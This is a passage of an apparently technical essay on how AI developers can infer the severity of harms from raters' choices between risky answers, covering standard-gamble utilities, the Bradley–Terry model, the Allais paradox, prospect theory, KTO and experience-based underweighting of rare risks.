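Health economists call this procedure the standard gamble and use it to compare illnesses. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, a British study of people's views on a complication of brain tumours, describes the usual form. A respondent chooses between living in a given health state and a gamble with probability $p$ of perfect health and $1-p$ of immediate death. The utility of the state is the $p$ at which she is indifferent between the two. If she would accept up to a 10% risk of death to escape the state,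 its utility is 0.9.

The same method works for two harms. Set the value of no harm at 0, a lost day at −1 and a lasting injury at $-S$. If she is indifferent between losing the day for certain and a 1 in 500 chance of the injury, with no harm otherwise, then

$$-1=\tfrac{1}{500}\times(-S)+\tfrac{499}{500}\times 0,$$

so $S=500$.

People usually can't name such a probability straight away, so interviewers search for it. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a study of breast reconstruction, the interviewer demonstrated the task with blindness as an example. She then offered a gamble with a 100% chance of the best result and lowered the chance step by step until the patient preferred a guaranteed intermediate result. Other interviewers jump between high and low risks, which makes respondents less likely to settle on a number just because the questions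 have reached it.

Mild harms are awkward to measure this way, because few people would accept any risk of death to avoid a bad week. A chained gamble first compares the mild harm with a moderate one, then the moderate harm with death. *Population-based utility scores for HPV infection and cervical squamous cell carcinoma*, a study of Australian Indigenous women, uses the formula

$$h_i=p_i+(1-p_i)\,h_k,$$

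where $h_k$ is the utility of the reference state and $p_i$ is the chance of full health at which the respondent is indifferent. If the reference state has utility 0.6 and she would accept a 5% chance of it to avoid the mild state, the mild state has utility $0.95+0.05\times0.6=0.98$.

Chaining lets people think about chances like 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 500. If a moderate injury is 20 times as bad as a lost day, and a severe injury is 25 times as bad as a moderate one, then the severe injury is 500 times as bad as the lost day. Errors in the ratios also multiply. If both ratios are 20% too high, the result is 720, or 44% too high.

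### What the health assistant's raters reveal

Now suppose raters see that the direct answer carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, and 90% of their choices favour it. With the values from before, the direct answer is better than the cautious one by $1.997-0.001H$. Under the Bradley–Terry model with noise scale $k$,

$$k\,(1.997-0.001H)=\ln 9\approx 2.197.$$

A noise scale of 2 gives an injury of size 898, a scale of 5 gives 1,558, and a scale of 1 gives −200, which would make the injury a benefit. All three fit the 90% figure equally well.

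A developer can avoid this ambiguity by varying the risk until the choices split evenly. Suppose that happens at 1 in 400. Then

$$k\,(0.9975\times3-0.0025H-1)=0.$$

For any positive $k$, the expression in brackets must be zero, which gives $H=797$. The table shows how often raters would choose the direct answer at various risks if the injury is this bad.

| Injury risk | Noise scale 2 | Noise scale 5 |
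|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 500 | 69% | 88% |
| 1 in 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 300 | 21% | 3% |
| 1 in 200 | 2% | under 0.01% |

The percentages depend heavily on the noise scale at every risk except 1 in 400. Even at that risk, noise affects how many comparisons the developer needs. With a noise scale of 2, 400 choices at this risk would estimate $H$ with a standard error of about 20.

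Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, prove a more general result that allows the noise scale to differ from one pair of options to the next. As long as the scale is positive and the errors are symmetrical, someone who values gambles by expected utility will still choose the better one at least half the time, so an even split means that the options are equally good. The choice between a logistic and a normal curve doesn't matter, since both give 50% at a gap of zero. Accidental clicks don't matter either if they are equally likely in both directions.

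Errors that favour one side do shift the estimate. If a tenth of raters overlook the injury warning and always pick the direct answer, the even split moves to a slightly higher risk. With a noise scale of 2, the developer would put the injury at about 755 instead of 797. This error is modest but would grow if more raters missed the warning. If raters disagree about how bad the injury is, the even split reflects roughly the median rater's view, which can be far from the average.

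Developers should also be careful about asking raters to name their indifference point and averaging the answers. Suppose a rater says 1 in 250 half the time and 1 in 1,000 the other half. The severe harm comes out 400 times as bad as the sure one if developers average the probabilities, but 625 times as bad if they average the implied ratios. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find a similar problem when people state how much money a gamble is worth to them. Under one common model of noise, an expected-utility maximiser could produce almost any pair of average valuations, depending on how risk-averse she is. Repeated choices at fixed odds take longer to collect but are easier to interpret.

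### What unlimited comparisons can identify

An AI system often acts over many steps, so a developer has to learn rewards for whole sequences of events. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which rewards a developer could recover from unlimited data. The paper defines a trajectory as a sequence of situations and actions, and its return as the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

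If raters compare trajectory fragments without noise, the developer learns which fragment has the higher return. In some environments, these comparisons determine everything about the rewards except their unit, because comparing several small rewards with one large reward gives information about their relative sizes. In others, any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero would fit the data equally well. Skalse and colleagues note that such ordinal information is not enough to find the best policy when the environment involves chance.

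Raters who make mistakes can be more informative than raters who don't. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the developer knows the noise scale, comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible step. Comparisons of complete trajectories still leave room for potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving, adjusted for the discounting of later rewards. If every possible starting situation has the same bonus, this shifts all returns by the same constant and changes no choices.

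Mistakes are informative here only because the formula makes their frequency depend on the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal magnitudes.

If raters compare lotteries over complete trajectories and choose by expected return, their choices determine the returns up to a zero point and a unit. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result applied to sequences of events. A Bradley–Terry model with a constant but unknown noise scale would also leave only the zero point and unit undetermined. The developer therefore learns as much from lotteries as from ideally noisy choices. With lotteries, she has to assume that raters maximise expected utility, but she doesn't have to assume anything about how often they err.

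### A demonstration on language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on a large scale, using choices made by language models rather than people. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid causing global devastation. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then repeated each question with the order of the outcomes reversed.

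To turn the answers into utilities, they used a version of Thurstone's model. Each outcome's utility varies around its own mean $\mu$ with its own variance $\sigma^2$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal curve, the model predicts that A beats B with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

Because the variances can differ, choices about some outcomes can be noisier than choices about others. Comparing all pairs would have taken too many questions, so the team repeatedly picked new pairs that it had rarely sampled and that had close estimated means.

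It then added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The team fitted a separate utility to each lottery and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The average gap between the two was smaller for more capable models. The same trend appeared for uncertain events without stated probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over individual candidates.

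This check is useful because it tests a scale built from choice frequencies against choices between gambles. If the fitted utilities are 0 for nothing and 2 for \$100, the even gamble should score 1. If it scores 1.4, the curve may have distorted the scale or the choices may violate independence, and the discrepancy alone doesn't show which. A small discrepancy is evidence that both assumptions are roughly right. But the main finding is a trend across models available by early 2025, and it doesn't show how human raters would value an injury.

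*Utility Engineering* also reports exchange rates between harms and benefits. In GPT-4o's choices, roughly ten American lives counted as much as one Japanese life. Such a rate is another kind of indifference point, where the number of lives varies instead of the probability. It should therefore depend less on the noise model than the size of a utility gap does, although Mazeika and colleagues used a fitted logarithmic curve to find which quantities were valued equally.

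### Allais's choices

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices to test it.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | \$1 million for certain | 89% chance of \$1 million, 10% of \$5 million, 1% of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of \$1 million, 89% of nothing | 10% chance of \$5 million, 90% of nothing |

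Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. Let nothing have utility 0, \$1 million utility 1 and \$5 million utility $x$. The first pick requires $1>0.89+0.10x$, so $x$ must be below 1.1. The second requires $0.10x>0.11$, so $x$ must be above 1.1, which means no utilities can account for both picks.

The measured size of a harm could therefore depend on the odds in the question. Suppose a rater is indifferent between losing a day for certain and a 1 in 500 chance of injury. Under the independence axiom, she should also be indifferent between a 10% chance of losing a day and a 1 in 5,000 chance of injury. If she is instead indifferent when the chance of injury is 1 in 2,000, the injury is 500 times as bad as a lost day by the first question and 200 times as bad by the second.

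It is surprisingly hard to establish how often people do this. Most experiments use a simpler version of Allais's test, called the common ratio test, in which the second pair of gambles is the first pair with all the chances of winning scaled down by the same factor. In a survey of 143 studies that Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite, 78% found results consistent with the effect. But noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person picks the sure option 88% of the time because its score is higher by 2. If all the chances fall to a quarter, the gap falls to 0.5, and she picks the corresponding option only 62% of the time, even though her noisy choices are based on expected utility throughout. (If her tastes fluctuate instead, but she maximises expected utility at every moment, the two frequencies should be equal.)

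McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to remove the noise by having 900 people state valuations for both gambles. They found no systematic common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object to using valuations and instead look for cases where the majority choice switches, which expected utility with symmetrical noise would not produce. By this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. But in McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, the figures are 10% and 10%, which suggests that researchers have mostly tested gambles where the effect is strong. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied a wider range of gambles and found regularities that none of the leading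 alternatives to expected utility explains. A developer therefore can't assume either that raters will violate independence or that they will satisfy it in any particular new set of gambles.

### Should a reward follow independence anyway?

A developer might want an AI system to follow the axiom even if raters do not. In the simplest argument for this, Allais's gambles are lotteries with 100 tickets. In the first choice, 89 of the tickets pay \$1 million whichever option a person picks, and in the second, the same 89 pay nothing. Only the other 11 tickets depend on the option picked, and the alternatives for them are the same in both choices: \$1 million on every ticket, or \$5 million on ten and nothing on one. It is hard to see why the 89 tickets should affect which option anyone prefers. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, reversed his own preference and wrote that he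 had "corrected an error".

Another defence of the independence axiom concerns choices made one after another. Someone with Allais's preferences has a ticket that pays \$1 million if an event with an 11% chance occurs. She pays a dollar to exchange that prize for a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of \$5 million, because she prefers a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. If the event occurs and she now prefers a certain million to the gamble, she pays another dollar to switch back, and has the original million but two dollars less. If the event does not occur, she has lost one dollar for nothing. If she would instead prefer the gamble to a certain million, someone can exploit her in the same way in Allais's first choice, by selling her the certain million and then the gamble. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends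 the axiom with an argument of this general type.

Someone who violates the independence axiom could avoid being exploited by sticking to her original plan, so the threat of exploitation applies only to people who reconsider at each step. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* questions whether this threat is enough to justify the axiom, and points out that people can rank gambles and choose consistently without it.

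A more practical argument applies to systems with many users. If a million people receive the direct answer, a risk of 1 in 1,000 leads to about 1,000 injuries and a risk of 1 in 400 to about 2,500. The number of injuries prevented is proportional to the reduction in risk. A rater may reasonably place extra value on certainty in her own life, but it is less obvious that a developer should give some of those injuries more weight because the risk started lower.

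In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people stand by their violations. They let participants decide whether six rules, including independence, should make choices for them. About 85% wanted the rules, compared with about 10% for deliberately absurd ones. When participants later broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third. These figures combine all six rules, so support for independence alone may differ.

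Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a modified design. They removed the absurd rules, which may have made the real ones look more attractive, and let everyone revise their choices. They tested four rules, including branch independence, the part of the axiom that Allais's choices violate. Roughly 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional. But they chose gambles in which people might break a rule to avoid regret, so the 70% figure is not a general estimate. A developer would learn more by showing raters their own inconsistent answers about the harms in question and letting them revise.

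### Do any training data contain gambles?

There appears to be no public dataset of human preferences for training AI systems in which raters see explicit probabilities of harm. The mixture of datasets in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) is typical. It contains nearly 800,000 samples from eight sources, including conversations, Reddit posts and reasoning tasks. About 27,000 come from a dataset in which experts compared answers for safety and helpfulness, without a stated chance that an answer would hurt someone.

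*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) aims to learn a person's preferences between lotteries over possible futures, but it proposes asking her to compare two partial sequences of events rather than two gambles with stated odds. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) comes closer, with two sets of 10,000 choices between a safe and a risky lottery. However, the labels come from a formula rather than from people, and the probability of the larger reward is always between 20% and 80%.

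Researchers have collected human choices between lotteries, but for other purposes. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses answers from about 1,300 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing to test whether language models can predict them. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) contains 1,000 choices, each answered by 31 people on average. A language model had rewritten the numerical gambles in everyday words, leaving out the probabilities. Raters see similar descriptions when an answer mentions a "small risk", but in this dataset the researchers know the real odds.

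A developer could build the missing dataset by attaching stated risks to pairs of answers and varying the risks until raters split evenly. But according to *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, an earlier study found a mailed paper version of the standard gamble impractical because many patients had trouble understanding it. Raters working alone at a screen might have the same trouble, especially with risks as small as 1 in 400.

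## When people do not weigh risks by their probabilities

If raters split evenly between the direct and cautious answers when the risk is 1 in 1,000, expected utility implies a severity of 1,997 for the injury. But the raters might be indifferent because they treat 1 in 1,000 as if it were closer to 1 in 50, or because a loss troubles them more than an equal gain pleases them. They would then judge the injury to be much less severe than that, and a developer who assumed expected utility would overestimate its severity however many comparisons she collected.

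### Cumulative prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. Both versions describe how people choose between gambles, whether or not they choose well.

According to the theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected. A day at a clinic is a loss to someone who planned to spend it at home, but a relief to someone who expected to be there for two. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Each extra unit of gain or loss also matters a little less than the one before. If $x$ is the distance from the reference point, its value is

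$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

Tversky and Kahneman asked people what various monetary gambles were worth to them. The median estimates from their answers were $\alpha=0.88$ for the curvature of the value function and $\lambda=2.25$ for loss aversion, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) recount in *KTO*. With these estimates, a gain of about 251 offsets a loss of 100.

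The theory also includes probability weighting, which means treating a probability as larger or smaller than it is when choosing. People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use Tversky and Kahneman's own formula,

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}}.$$

Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\delta$ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A value of 1 would mean no distortion. In 1998 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed another formula with a similar shape,

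$$w(p)=\exp\!\big(-(-\ln p)^{\delta}\big).$$

The value of a gamble is the sum of $\pi_i\,v(x_i)$ over its outcomes, where $\pi_i$ is the weight of outcome $i$. If there is only one possible gain and one possible loss, each weight is simply $w$ of that outcome's probability. With several losses, the order matters. Listing them from the worst,

$$\pi_i=w(p_1+\dots+p_i)-w(p_1+\dots+p_{i-1}),$$

and gains work the same way, starting from the best. Suppose a drug causes a severe injury in 1 case in 1,000 and a mild one in 9 cases in 1,000. Under Prelec's formula with $\delta=0.69$, the severe injury gets a weight of 0.0225, which is 22.5 times its probability. The mild injury gets 0.0343, less than four times its probability. The distortion is greatest for the worst outcome.

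### How far off the inferred harm can be

The table shows the weight that each formula gives to a single possible loss, with $\delta=0.69$ in both.

| Actual probability | Prelec's formula | Tversky and Kahneman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.169 | 0.170 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0225 | 0.0084 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0098 | 0.0017 |

The formulas give about the same weight to a probability of 1 in 10, but at 1 in 10,000 Prelec's is more than five times as large. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value 0.69 by fitting their own formula, so there is no reason to expect it to work in Prelec's for very rare events.

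For the health assistant, take the cautious answer as the reference point. The direct answer then offers a gain of 2 with a probability of 0.999 and a loss of size $L$ with a probability of 0.001. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the rater treats the near-certain gain as certain and has linear values, so $\alpha=1$. With loss aversion of 2.25 and Prelec's weight, she is indifferent when

$$2=2.25\times0.0225\times L,$$

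which gives $L\approx39.5$. A developer who assumes expected utility observes the same indifference and solves $0.999\times2=0.001L$, which gives 1,998. Her estimate of the harm is about 51 times too large. With Tversky and Kahneman's weight, $L$ is 106 and the estimate is 19 times too large. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.88 reduces the two factors to about 34 and 11.

Arguably, not all of the factor of 51 is error. If losses really matter more to the rater than equal gains, and her reference point stays fixed, then the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 is part of how bad the injury is for her, and expected utility can include it. In that case the developer's error comes only from probability weighting, and is a factor of 22.5 under Prelec's formula or 8.4 under Tversky and Kahneman's.

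But the rater's reference point can change. Suppose the user has asked for a dose, so she takes quick relief as her reference point. The cautious answer becomes a certain loss of 2, and the direct answer a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $H+3$, where $H$ is the size of the injury as before. Loss aversion now multiplies both losses by the same factor, so it cancels out. Under Prelec's formula, she is indifferent when $H$ is about 86, more than twice the value of about 39 when the cautious answer was her reference point, even though her view of the three outcomes has not changed.

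A developer can test for probability weighting by estimating how bad raters consider the same injury at different odds, each time adjusting the everyday benefit until raters split evenly. If raters weigh outcomes by their probabilities, the estimates will match. Under Prelec's formula, the estimate at 1 in 1,000 would be about four times the estimate at 1 in 100, and under Tversky and Kahneman's formula it would be about twice. This test does not detect loss aversion, because the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both estimates.

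### Building risk attitudes into the reward model

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, put expected utility and prospect theory in turn inside the Bradley–Terry model. They describe each outcome $o$ by a list of features $\phi(o)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of these, $\theta^{\top}\phi(o)$. The versions differ in how they value an action:

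$$V_{\text{EU}}=\sum_i p_i\,\theta^{\top}\phi(o_i),\qquad V_{\text{CPT}}=\sum_i \pi_i\,v\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(o_i)-c\big).$$

Here $c$ is the reference point, and the weights $\pi_i$ come from Prelec's formula.

In the experiment, a simulated robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene the robot can take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Tung and colleagues simulated every action 50 times, with pedestrians behaving differently each time. They recorded the robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian (weighted 0.10 in the true reward), how far it made pedestrians deviate (−0.20), its progress (0.30), the smoothness of its path (0.05) and the number of collisions (−0.25).

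Synthetic raters, which are programs that choose by known rules, then compared pairs of actions. One rater maximised expected utility, another followed prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, and a third had stronger biases, with loss aversion of 3 and a weighting parameter of 0.5. One learner estimated the reward weights from these choices on the assumption that the rater maximised expected utility, while the other estimated the reward weights and the prospect theory parameters together.

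Tung and colleagues measured regret in scenes not used for training, averaging over five random seeds. Regret is the value lost by taking the learned model's preferred action instead of the rater's. When the rater maximised expected utility, the expected-utility learner had lower regret, because the prospect theory learner used data to estimate parameters it did not need. For both raters that followed prospect theory, the prospect theory learner had substantially lower regret. Its regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

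Each learner therefore did best when its assumptions matched the rater's. This is expected, but it shows that a mismatch can lead to worse choices in practice. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner fits risk-averse choices by distorting the reward, whereas the prospect theory learner can separate rewards from risk attitudes. The regret results only partly support this, because regret measures how good a model's chosen actions are, not how accurate its learned weights are.

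The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare harms. With 50 simulations per action, the smallest probability above zero is 1 in 50. At that probability, the loss weight is 0.077 under Prelec's formula and 0.062 under Tversky and Kahneman's, so combining one formula with the other's parameters makes little difference, though it would make a large difference at 1 in 1,000. The raters were synthetic, not human, and had access to all 50 outcomes of an action, whereas people in such studies usually watch one recording per action.

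Six years earlier, Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost \$500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most participants chose to stop when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, which was the better choice on average. Most also chose to stop when the chance was only 5%, although accelerating was then better on average. They did so whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide, and whether or not they knew the exact odds.

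In a second study, 50 people chose which of two cup towers to build with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth slightly more on average, at 21 points, but a large majority chose the stable one. A Bradley–Terry model that scores options by their average points cannot reproduce this, because it always gives the higher-scoring option at least a 50% chance of being chosen. A prospect theory model fitted the choices much better.

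The better fit is weak evidence for prospect theory specifically. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the participants' choices and scored them on the same choices, which favours the model with more parameters. Ordinary expected utility could also explain the tower choices if 105 points felt less than five times as good as 20. A small laboratory test with ten people is stronger evidence that the prospect theory model is useful. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that used prospect theory anticipated this and got in their way less, so they finished sooner. It could predict their caution without acting cautiously itself. A system trained on a learned reward would have trouble doing this if the reward reflected the raters' risk attitudes.

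### What KTO took from prospect theory

*KTO* stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training language models. It uses single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. As in direct preference optimisation, the trained policy implies a score for each answer, $r=\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. KTO gives the answer the value

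$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

and training raises the average value.

The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied score of the policy's own answers, and the method estimates it roughly. A logistic curve replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function because the power function made training numerically unstable. Like the original, the logistic curve flattens for large gains and large losses, and $\beta$ controls how quickly. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ replace the loss aversion parameter.

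Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually worked best when desirable answers had between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as undesirable ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable answers more total weight. They leave out probability weighting, arguing that people never see the full range of answers a language model might give.

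KTO therefore does not model how people respond to a small chance of harm, despite its name. Its gains and losses are changes in how likely the model is to write an answer, not things that happen to a user. If a rater marks both a fatal dose and a clumsy sentence as undesirable, both get the same $\lambda_U$. The flat ends of the curve could also be a problem for safety, because an answer whose score is very far from the reference point has almost no effect on training. This protects the model from mislabeled examples, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, but it can also keep the model from learning from hard examples, which could include a dangerous answer that the policy strongly favours.

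The method matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one comparison it raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5. Replacing the curve with a straight line reduced the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1. These results show that the curve is useful for training, but not whether it describes anyone's attitude to risk.

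Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that the arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley–Terry scores matters when the reference point is fixed. Changing the constant then alters the size of each answer's gain or loss without changing any choice, so comparisons cannot show where gains end and losses begin.

*MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts KTO's loss to robot control, where each stretch of movement is labeled safe or unsafe. This version keeps the reference point and the separate weights for the two labels, and it also has no probability weighting.

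### Risks people read about and risks they experience

In most experiments behind prospect theory, researchers tell participants the probabilities. In everyday life, people more often learn about a risk from experience, and they may then give rare events too little weight.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested this with 100 students in Haifa. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each click drew a result from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each percentage in the table comes from 25 students.

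| Option | Alternative | Chose the option after reading | Chose the option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The first row is the closest to a safety problem. Most students who read about the rare loss paid to avoid it, while most who sampled the outcomes took the risk.

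Small samples explain much of the difference. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button, and an event with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, someone who has seen 100 cases has a 90% chance of never having seen the harm. It takes 693 cases to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

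Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description. As Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that it could, because people might weigh what they had seen in the usual way but have seen too little. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for sampling error. *Experience and rationality under risk* adds that the original finding was about choices, and that such a gap can occur even if rare events do not get too little weight in prospect theory's formula. The gap is also not confined to rare events, since Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found one for 50% chances. When people learned from experience, they took more risks with gains than with losses,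 the reverse of the usual pattern for described gambles.

For a developer, why a rater misweights a risk matters less than whether she overweights or underweights it. Suppose a rater has rarely seen the injury and treats a 1 in 1,000 risk as 1 in 10,000. With loss aversion of 2.25, she is indifferent between the two answers when the injury is about 8,900 units below the cautious answer. A developer who assumes expected utility still infers 1,998. That is less than a quarter of the true figure, whereas the earlier estimate was 51 times too large.

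The choice of raters could therefore affect whether rare risks get too much weight or too little. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents may read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever after vaccination and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures, while a doctor also knows from experience that side effects are rare and may never have seen a severe one. A developer who replaces lay raters with doctors to get better judgments might end up with judgments that give rare side effects too little weight instead of too much. Nobody appears to have tested this on the people who compare answers for AI training.

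### Whether to copy, correct or ask about risk attitudes

Even with a perfect description of how raters treat risk, a developer has to decide whether the AI system should treat risk the same way.

Expected utility is the usual standard for correcting how people weigh risks. Under this standard, people can dislike risks with money, since an extra dollar may be worth less to someone who already has many, but they can't care about the spread of outcomes once each outcome has its proper value. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) shows how demanding this is with two coin tosses. The first offers a gain of 10 units of value or a loss of 1, and the second offers a gain of 1,000,010 or a loss of 1,000,001. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them because both are worth 4.5 units on average, but hardly anyone else would be.

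The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can reasonably care about more than the average. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

$$u_{\text{worse}}+r(p)\,\big(u_{\text{better}}-u_{\text{worse}}\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the better outcome. The function $r$ is the person's risk attitude. If $r(p)=p$, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, she discounts the chance of doing better than the worst case. With $p^2$ and a 1 in 1,000 risk, the direct answer is better than the cautious one only if the injury is smaller than about 998, compared with 1,997 under expected utility.

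Unlike prospect theory, Buchak's theory has no shifting reference point, and a person who follows it need not be wrong about any probability. She may think that securing something decent is a better way to get what she wants than gambling on something excellent. The Allais choices therefore need not be mistakes. But the theory does not justify every degree of caution. The function $p^2$ roughly doubles the weight of a rare disaster, whereas Prelec's formula multiplied it by 22.5. A person would need a much more extreme risk attitude than $p^2$ to defend that figure on reflection.

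Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an AI system's attitude to risk should depend on what the system is for. If it acts as a person's representative, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings in her name, it should take the risks that she would take. If it is a tool for getting good results, developers can set its risk attitude or offer a choice of several. They compare such tools to investment funds. In an example from the broker Charles Schwab, \$10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about \$390,000 in a conservative portfolio and \$892,000 in an aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44%. Copying a client's caution in every small decision could cost her a great deal over a lifetime.

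Another question is whether people value their risk attitudes for their own sake. Suppose an adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings, wins, and leaves her slightly richer. If she was cautious only to protect her money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds having risks taken with her savings, the gamble was bad for her even though it paid off. In the second case, anyone acting for her has a reason to copy her attitude, but only within limits. A self-driving car should not imitate an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, because that would endanger other people.

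A health assistant has many users whose attitudes to risk it does not know. Buchak argued in 2017 that when deciding for people whose attitudes are unknown, one should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This rule protects people who could not accept the gamble, but it also withholds quick relief from those who would gladly take the risk. A developer would still have to decide which attitudes are reasonable.

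A developer can ask people about their risk attitudes, but the answers depend on how she asks. Clatterbuck and colleagues review evidence that choices between hypothetical lotteries are a poor guide to a person's risk attitude. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people were more cautious when real money was at stake, and that they grew more cautious as the stakes rose only if the money was real. In a later review, they found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the method. This complicates using gambles to measure harms, because the developer's raters will never suffer the injuries they compare.

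Simply asking people how willing they were to take risks did better. In a survey of about 22,000 people in Germany, answers to this question predicted choices in experiments with real money. For this reason, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that sorting users into a few ready-made risk classes may work better than learning each person's attitude from comparisons. People's answers to the question are too coarse to show how much weight they would want to give a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, but they might show whether they want extra caution at all.

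Developers have less reason to copy probability weighting than to copy a considered dislike of risk. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, students' choices about a rare loss depended on whether they had read a description of the risk or learned about it by sampling outcomes. A system that copied those choices would be cautious or reckless depending on how the developer had presented the risk. A better approach would be to estimate the weighting, correct the inferred size of the harm for it, and then apply the real probabilities and any extra caution that users say they want.

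But the correction is accurate only if the developer uses a formula that fits the raters. If Tversky and Kahneman's formula describes them and she uses Prelec's, she will correct too much. For any injury with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, her estimate of how serious the raters consider it will be too low by a factor of 2.7.

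## Separating how likely raters think a harm is from how bad they think it is

A weighting formula describes how a rater weights a probability she already has in mind. When she compares two ordinary answers about a painkiller, she has to estimate that probability herself, and the developer never sees her estimate.

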